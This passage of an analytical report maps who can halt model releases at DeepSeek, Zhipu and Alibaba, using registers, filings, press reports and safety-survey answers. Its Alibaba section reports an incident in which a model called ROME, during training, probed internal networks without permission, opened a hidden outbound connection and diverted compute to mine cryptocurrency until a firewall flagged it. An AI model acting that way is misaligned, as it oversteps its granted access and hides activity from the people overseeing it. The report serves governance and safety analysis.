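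The reaction to the leak is better evidence that Liang can stop something. DeepSeek told some prospective investors that its second funding round was on hold, reportedly because he was unhappy about the publicity. *DeepSeek Pauses Funding Round After Viral Comments on US-China AI Competition* (China Money Network, 2026) and *딥시크, 창업자 발언 유출에 2차 펀딩 중단?* (한, 2026) both relay a Bloomberg report based on unnamed people, so they count as one source. DeepSeek did not respond to Bloomberg, and an insider told 한 that the information was unreliable. But in August the Chinese magazine Caijing, citing several people involved in the deal, reported that the round had paused and then restarted.

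DeepSeek had been seeking at least 10 billion yuan and was about to sign the agreements. If the reports are right, Liang was able to stop the deal because he was displeased. This supports the view that he has effective authority over the company's biggest decisions, though resuming a funding round is easier than reversing an upload of weights.

### Public statements by Zhipu and Alibaba executives

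Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, signed the October 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence, according to the Future of Life Institute. His endorsement does not bind anyone at Zhipu. Zhang could change his mind, another chief executive could ignore it, and an engineer could not use it to refuse a manager's order to upload a model. It would become a company rule if Zhipu's board adopted it, or if a written release policy specified which models the company would hold back and who would decide.

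A month earlier, at Alibaba's cloud conference in September 2025, chief executive Eddie Wu had taken a very different position, describing artificial superintelligence as the ultimate goal. He also presented open models as Alibaba's strategy and compared Qwen's future role to Android's. This is modest evidence that the policy of publishing weights is set at Wu's level or with his approval. It does not show who would decide whether to release a particular model that failed a safety test.

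Zhang sounds more likely than Wu to stop a dangerous project, but this comparison is based on speeches or signatures. Neither man was explaining his company's decision to release or withhold a model.

Launch announcements are usually even less informative about who can halt a release. According to DW's *阿里云推出AI旗舰模型 称超越DeepSeek-V3* (2025), Alibaba released an updated Qwen model on the evening of 28 January 2025 and claimed that it was better than DeepSeek-V3. That was Lunar New Year's Eve, when most offices in China are closed. Somebody at Alibaba may have hurried the launch to answer DeepSeek, but the performance claim does not show who.

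### Reported guidance from officials

Journalists have reported several cases in which officials privately told AI companies what to do. The accounts below all rely on unnamed sources, and neither the companies nor the authorities seem to have publicly confirmed them.

- **Travel.** In February 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that the authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. The Information reported in March that some DeepSeek employees had handed in their passports.
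- **Investment.** The same report in The Information described officials screening investors who wanted to meet DeepSeek's leaders.
- **Chips and release timing.** In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei chips instead of Nvidia's. Technical problems then delayed a launch planned for May.
- **Chip purchases.** In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that the CAC had told companies including Alibaba to stop testing and ordering an Nvidia chip designed for China. Reuters reported in January 2026 that the authorities had conditionally approved DeepSeek's purchase of more powerful Nvidia chips.

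The August 2025 report is the most relevant because it connects official guidance to a delayed model. The long wait for V4 is consistent with the report. When V4 came out, Chen wrote that DeepSeek was sharing its work "after 484 days". A shortage of computing power could also explain much of the delay. Even if the report is right, the delay was a side effect of officials wanting DeepSeek to use Chinese chips.

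The leaked transcript also suggests that the guidance on chips was not a strict order, at least by May 2026. Liang says DeepSeek works closely with Huawei and has an allocation of about 16,000 of its newest chips, which he wants to use to improve Huawei's software. But he also says that most of the machines DeepSeek is about to buy use Nvidia chips, and that he will take as many as he can get at a reasonable price. He blames the shortage on limited supply and mentions no instruction from officials.

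The reports on travel and investment are less direct evidence about release decisions. They suggest that officials regard DeepSeek's staff and ownership as matters of national interest and can influence the company without publishing an order. It is reasonable to infer that officials could ask it to delay a model in the same way, but none of the reports describes them requesting a delay because of a dangerous capability.

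### Why silence in state media is weak evidence

State media rarely report internal disagreements or cancelled launches at favoured companies, so the absence of a report is weak evidence that neither occurred. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a developer cancelled a launch last year, and a 5% chance that state media would report a cancellation if there were one. If no report appears, the chance of a cancellation falls only to about 19%. These figures are invented, but the result will be similar whenever reporting is this unlikely.

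Silence in the commercial press deserves somewhat more weight. Bloomberg and Caijing reported DeepSeek's funding pause, which was embarrassing for the company. But that news came from people involved in the deal, and outside investors were waiting to sign. If DeepSeek cancelled a model it had never announced, perhaps only its own employees would know.

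## Combining the sources: who can halt a release at DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba

No public source names the person who could halt a model release at DeepSeek, Zhipu or Alibaba, but together the registers, filings, survey answers and news reports rule out many candidates and make a few very likely. An authority map sets out this evidence in a table. Its rows are the people and bodies that might halt a release, and its columns are the four release decisions: publishing weights, opening an API, launching a consumer app and using a model internally.

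### How to build an authority map

Each cell shows whether the model would stay unreleased if this actor refused, even though others in the company wanted to go ahead. For internal use, it shows whether the actor's refusal would make staff stop using the model. We assume that the actor already knows about the danger. That is often doubtful, but without this assumption the map could not distinguish a powerless board from an uninformed one.

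An investigator can fill in the cells in this order:

1. Choose a date for the whole map, because shareholdings and reporting lines change within months.
2. Look for a document that gives the actor power over this kind of release, or a reliable record of the actor using it. Mark these cells "documented".
3. Where there is no such document, consider the actor's votes, post and past behaviour. Mark these cells "inferred" and add a degree of confidence.
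4. Mark the rest "unknown".
5. Note the source and the date of the evidence itself, which may be much older than the page it appears on.
6. For each actor who seems able to stop a release, ask who could overrule them.

In the maps below, "very likely" means a probability of at least 90%, "likely" 60% to 90%, "possible" 20% to 60% and "unlikely" less than 20%. These probabilities are judgements rather than calculations, but giving numbers makes them easier to dispute.

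WireScreen similarly grades each figure in its ownership data internally as filed, measured, reported or assessed. It also treats registered ownership, look-through interest and voting control as separate measurements. An authority map mainly needs voting control.

The same company's August 2026 report shows why step 5 matters. It lists Zhou Jingren as chief technology officer of Alibaba Cloud, but its descriptions of people are shortened versions of profiles published in February 2025. On its own, the report is therefore evidence only of Zhou's job in early 2025, before Alibaba reorganised its AI teams.

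### DeepSeek: one person with nearly all the votes

| Actor | Weights | API | App | Internal use | Main evidence and its date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liang Wenfeng, founder | Inferred: very likely | Inferred: very likely | Inferred: very likely | Inferred: very likely | Company register, November 2026; Exovera, January 2025 |
| Board (Pei Tian as sole director in January 2025) | Inferred: unlikely | Inferred: unlikely | Inferred: unlikely | Inferred: unlikely | Exovera, January 2025 |
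| General manager (also Pei Tian in January 2025) | Inferred: unlikely | Inferred: unlikely | Inferred: unlikely | Inferred: unlikely | Exovera, January 2025 |
| Model team leads, acting together | Inferred: possible | Unknown | Unknown | Inferred: possible | Leaked investor transcript, May 2026 |
| Safety team | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | AIIA commitments, December 2024; Future of Life Institute, July 2026 |
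| Party organisation | Inferred: unlikely | Inferred: unlikely | Inferred: unlikely | Inferred: unlikely | Company register, November 2026; web searches, late 2026 |
| Regulator (CAC) | Inferred: likely | Documented for services to the Chinese public | Documented | Inferred: likely | Generative AI measures, 2023; press reports, 2025 |

The answers in Liang's row are based mainly on his votes, which let him replace any director or manager who defied him. DeepSeek also relied entirely on his personal wealth until the June 2026 funding round, according to Yang and colleagues. The answer is the same in all four columns because he has power over the people who carry out releases, whatever form a release takes.

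How closely Liang follows releases is harder to establish. Exovera's profile is good evidence that he was close to the research in January 2025, but weaker evidence that he would have heard about every bad test result. If all the researchers in the profile had literally reported to him, he would have had 139 direct reports. The profile also lists Wu Yu as leader of the post-training team, so some researchers probably took problems to a team leader first. Post-training is the stage at which developers teach a model what to refuse, so Wu's team would have been among the first to see a dangerous answer. DeepSeek has also grown since January 2025.

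Pei Tian's two rows are "unlikely" because Liang could have replaced Pei, whatever powers the posts carried on paper.

DeepSeek's senior researchers may instead have the real veto, with Liang approving whatever they agree on. His leaked remarks about seeking consensus support this account, and a launch would surely be delayed if several of the people who built the model refused to prepare it.

This account is persuasive about the researchers but not about Liang, because their ability to obstruct a launch would not remove his ability to forbid one. Both could have a veto. The public role of Chen Deli, a senior researcher, adds little to the case for a researchers' veto. The Digital Today article that called him the company's new public face also reported that ownership changes had strengthened Liang's control.

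DeepSeek's safety row is unknown because nothing published connects the company's head of AI governance to release decisions. According to the Future of Life Institute, the governance head spoke about ethical guardrails at an open-source conference in September 2025. This person may be the safety leader that DeepSeek promised to designate when it signed the AIIA commitments.

Researchers at the security firm Wiz found a DeepSeek database open to the internet, containing more than a million records, including users' chats. They could find no security contact, so they sent mass emails and messages to LinkedIn profiles they guessed were relevant. DeepSeek never replied, but somebody locked the database within about 30 minutes. Someone at the company could evidently close off an exposed system quickly, but because that person's name and job title are unknown, the incident belongs in the notes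 to the map and not in a cell.

The CAC's row is partly inferred because its rules do not mention publishing weights and exempt internal use. Still, it is hard to imagine DeepSeek publishing a model after the CAC had firmly told it not to. In January 2025 Reuters reported that Beijing had instructed the company not to speak to the media without approval, and DeepSeek's public silence since then fits that report. But Liang seems to have treated official guidance about Chinese chips as flexible, so those two cells are "likely" rather than "very likely".

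### Zhipu: a chief executive, a board and an incident commander

| Actor | Weights | API | App | Internal use | Main evidence and its date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founder group of eight shareholders | Inferred: possible | Inferred: possible | Inferred: possible | Inferred: possible | Zhipu's meeting records, June and November 2026 |
| Board | Inferred: likely | Inferred: likely | Inferred: likely | Inferred: likely | Company Law, in force since July 2024; Zhipu's filings, June 2026 |
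| Zhang Peng, chief executive | Inferred: likely | Inferred: likely | Inferred: likely | Inferred: likely | Zhipu's filings, June 2026 |
| Tang Jie, chief scientist | Inferred: possible | Unknown | Unknown | Inferred: possible | Future of Life Institute, July 2026 |
| Safety Center and incident commander | Unknown | Before launch: unknown. After launch, inferred: likely | Before launch: unknown. After launch, inferred: likely | Inferred: likely | Future of Life Institute, July 2026 |
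| Party organisation | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Web search, late 2026 |
| Regulator (CAC) | Inferred: likely | Documented for services to the Chinese public | Documented | Inferred: likely | Generative AI measures, 2023 |

Nobody at Zhipu has a position like Liang's. The founder group has no majority among shareholders or on the board. Its row is marked "possible" because the founders in the group have personal influence, which meeting records cannot measure.

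Zhang Peng's row is an inference from his job as chief executive. A chief executive normally decides whether a product is ready, and no filing reserves that decision for anyone else. The board could overrule or replace him, but a majority of directors would have to favor releasing a model he had called dangerous, a serious step for a listed company. His refusal would therefore probably hold, and so would the board's if it met in time.

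The evidence for the safety row is more direct. Zhipu told the Future of Life Institute that it has an incident commander and has run a rollback test that included models in internal use. It also reported testing a way to restrict particular functions, such as web browsing, worldwide. In an emergency, the commander could therefore switch off a dangerous function and leave the rest of the service running. The commander's role before a launch is unknown.

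The institute's grading sheet prints these answers in the entry for Alibaba Cloud, which did not answer the survey. They are very probably Zhipu's, because they match the options in Zhipu's column of the survey table almost word for word. Someone who read only the grading sheet would conclude that Alibaba has a named incident commander with a round-the-clock duty roster, and that Zhipu has neither.

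The evidence on internal use is clearer. The Future of Life Institute lists several safeguards under Zhipu's own name. The company logs all staff inputs to its models and all outputs, keeps the logs for at least 30 days and analyses them all for abnormal activity. It also monitors outputs as they appear and uses software to edit or replace suspicious ones automatically. These measures could reveal that a model was misbehaving before anyone had proposed releasing it, but it is unclear who would then order staff to stop using it. The incident commander is most likely to do so, since the rollback test covered internal models.

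The main reason to doubt that Zhang has final authority is that researchers might follow Tang Jie, the chief scientist, rather than the chief executive. If they did, the most important person at Zhipu would be someone who is not on the board and whom few of its filings discuss.

The documents do not rule this out, but it is less of a problem for two reasons. Both men have acknowledged the need to prepare for extreme risks from AI, according to the Future of Life Institute, so a disagreement over a plainly dangerous model seems less likely than at most companies. Zhang also holds the formal position, which would matter if the two disagreed and staff had to choose whom to obey. A report that one of them had held back a GLM model the other wanted to release would be far better evidence on this question than further study of shareholdings.

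Zhipu's Party row is marked "unknown", while DeepSeek's is marked "unlikely". Liang controls the votes at DeepSeek, so a Party branch would be unlikely to succeed in blocking a release, whatever its rules. No single person has that control at Zhipu, so any role the company's articles of association give the Party organisation could matter more. The Zhipu row is based only on a general web search, which did not cover the articles.

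China's National Cyber Security Information Centre publicly named Zhipu's Qingyan chatbot for collecting more information than users had authorised. This is evidence that regulators examine the app, but publicly naming a product does not suspend it, and the complaint was about privacy, not a dangerous capability.

### Alibaba: a long chain of command and two safety layers

| Actor | Weights | API | App | Internal use | Main evidence and its date |
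|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba Partnership | Inferred: unlikely | Inferred: unlikely | Inferred: unlikely | Inferred: unlikely | Alibaba's articles of association |
| Board | Inferred: likely | Inferred: likely | Inferred: likely | Inferred: likely | Alibaba's articles of association |
| Eddie Wu, chief executive | Inferred: very likely | Inferred: very likely | Inferred: very likely | Inferred: very likely | Reorganisation, March 2026 |
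| Zhou Jingren, head of the Qwen laboratory | Inferred: possible | Inferred: possible | Unknown | Inferred: possible | Reorganisation, March 2026 |
| Qwen safety staff and Alibaba security team | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Inferred: possible | Future of Life Institute, July 2026 |
| Party organisation | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Johnson's account of its secretary, last firm date November 2019 |
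| Regulator (CAC) | Inferred: likely | Documented for services to the Chinese public | Documented | Inferred: likely | Generative AI measures, 2023 |

The staff who control all four kinds of release report to Eddie Wu, directly or indirectly. Only the board could overrule him, and directors are very unlikely to insist on publishing a model he wants to withhold. Wu's power to halt a release is therefore almost as strong as Liang's. Liang's power comes from his votes, while Wu's comes with the job of chief executive and would pass to his successor if Alibaba replaced him.

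The roles of the two safety layers are the least certain, because neither team's powers are public. The Future of Life Institute's account of an incident at Alibaba helps a little. During a routine training run, an Alibaba model called ROME began probing internal networks without instruction or permission. It opened a hidden connection from an Alibaba Cloud server to an outside address and diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency.

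Alibaba's research team did not catch the model, but the company's managed firewall did, by flagging a burst of security violations. The unusual traffic kept coinciding with particular training episodes. The incident supports the idea that a second layer can detect what the first one misses. It is also why the safety row has one "possible", since people who can detect such traffic can often block it.

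A firewall alert is automatic, so it does not show that a security official had the authority to stop the training run, or that anyone did so against the researchers' wishes. Alibaba staff described the incident in their own research paper, which suggests that the security team and the researchers cooperated. Telling the Qwen laboratory not to publish a finished model would be a far more senior decision than blocking suspicious traffic, which is a routine security task.

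An engineer with a warning might not go to either team. Alibaba's code of ethics tells employees to report violations to a compliance officer and promises that nobody will retaliate. That officer has no known say over Qwen releases. The code's reporting rule covers breaches of the law, the code and company policies, so it would apply to a dangerous model only if releasing the model broke one of these. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers also cited a case of retaliation against an employee who had reported a sexual assault, which might make others hesitate to report.

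Wu may also have little to do with ordinary launches. Alibaba is so large that he may never be consulted about the release of one more Qwen model. Zhou may make the actual decisions, or a project leader whom no filing names. Lin Junyang, who left in March 2026, may have been such a leader. If so, an engineer trying to stop a launch that evening should call the laboratory, and a map that listed Wu first would be misleading.

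This is probably right about routine releases. It does not change Wu's row, which concerns whether his refusal would hold, not how often he refuses. But it suggests that the map understates what people inside the laboratory can do. They may have considerable power to hold back a small model for a week, as long as nobody senior is waiting for it. They would probably need Wu's agreement to hold back a flagship model that he has already promised to customers.

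The Party row remains unknown, even though far more is public about Alibaba's Party committee than about DeepSeek's or Zhipu's. The best evidence concerns a Party secretary who also held senior management jobs, and it predates Qwen.

### How far a signature or a refusal should change an estimate

The maps rely on many pieces of weak evidence, each of which is easy to overweight. An example with invented probabilities shows how to avoid this. Suppose that 30% of AI developers have a safety lead who can block a launch, and that 90% of developers with such a lead would sign the AIIA commitments, compared with 75% of those without one.

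Out of 1,000 companies, 300 would have a lead who can block a launch, and 270 of those would sign. Of the other 700, 525 would sign. So 270 of the 795 signatories, or about 34%, would have such a lead. A signature raises the estimate only slightly from 30% because companies without such a lead sign almost as readily as companies with one.

Declining to sign would be more informative. Only 30 companies with such a lead would decline, compared with 175 without one, so the estimate would fall to about 15%. DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba all signed, so the commitments give no reason to rank one above another.

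Now suppose a reliable source reports that a safety lead refused a release and the model did not go out. Such a report might exist for 20% of companies whose lead can block a launch and 1% of the others, for example because a journalist credited the safety lead with the chief executive's decision. That gives 60 companies whose lead can block a launch and 7 whose lead cannot, so the estimate rises to about 90%.

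The result depends heavily on how rare mistaken reports are. If 5% of companies without such a lead had a mistaken report, there would be 35 mistaken reports instead of 7, and the estimate would rise only to about 63%. An investigator who finds a report of a refusal should therefore spend most of the remaining time checking who refused.

Finding no report of a refusal is only weak evidence that a company has no lead who can block a launch. On the same figures, 933 of the 1,000 companies would have no report, and 240 of those would still have such a lead. The estimated chance that a company has one would fall from 30% to about 26%.

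### Recurring errors

- **Treating ownership as daily management.** The usual sign is a percentage standing alone as evidence that somebody approves launches. WireScreen's figure of 81.6% for Liang's stake in August 2026 was a share of the economic interest in a company. It could not show whether he looked at test results, and WireScreen itself warns that ownership is not the same as control.

- **Treating the legal representative as the decision-maker.** The sign is a name that comes from the register and appears in no account of how the company builds its models. Exovera's profile includes a table of eight companies and partnerships connected to High-Flyer and DeepSeek, with the legal representative or managing partner of each. Liang's name is not among them. At High-Flyer's parent company, the profile lists Xu Jin as legal representative but adds that his positions there were later suspended,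 and it identifies Liang as the actual controller.

- **Treating a team as a veto.** Verbs such as "oversees", "reviews" and "participates in" are a warning, since people can do all of these and still lose the argument. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers raised the safety framework grades of Zhipu and Alibaba slightly because both have dedicated safety teams. That is reasonable in an index of safety practices. In an authority map, a team's existence justifies adding a row but not filling in its cells.

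- **Counting several reports of one filing as independent sources.** The sign is that the same figures appear at almost the same time, all credited to a data platform. In April 2026, Yicai's *DeepSeek Founder Injects Own Funds to Lift Chinese AI Firm’s Registered Capital* took Liang's new 34% stake from Tianyancha. DIGITIMES and The Standard's *DeepSeek increases registered capital by over 50pc* took it from Qichacha, as did the report that Digital Today relayed. The four articles and two platforms all lead back to one entry in the company register.

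- **Treating missing evidence as missing authority.** The sign is a "no" whose only support is a search that found nothing. On decision-making at DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba, the Future of Life Institute could cite only the commitment to designate a safety leader. This reflects what the companies have published, and some of what they have not published certainly exists. Zhipu, for instance, told the institute that it had an internal plan for keeping very advanced AI under control but had not released it.

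Repeated reports are especially misleading when the original relies on unnamed sources. Reuters' *China's AI startup DeepSeek closes over $7b funding with unusual deal structure* repeats Yang and colleagues' account that investors have no votes, and other news sites then carried the Reuters version. The partnership's later appearance in the register was new evidence, but the further articles about the missing votes only repeated the original account.

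With the invented figures, one report of a refusal raised the estimate to about 90%. If three newspapers copied that report and an investigator counted each copy as a new source, the estimate would rise above 99.9%, even though all the reports might repeat one journalist's misunderstanding.

### Checklist for judging someone else's map

1. Does each entry have a date, and is it the date of the evidence or only of the article that repeats it?
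2. If a row has the same answer in all four columns, does the author explain why?
3. For each "documented" entry, which words grant the power, or which recorded case shows the actor using it?
4. Does the map distinguish stopping a launch from withdrawing a service that is already running?
5. Who could overrule each actor who seems able to stop a release, and how quickly?
6. Do sources that agree with each other have different origins?
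7. Where did the author search before writing "no" or "unknown"?
8. What new document or event would change the most important entry?
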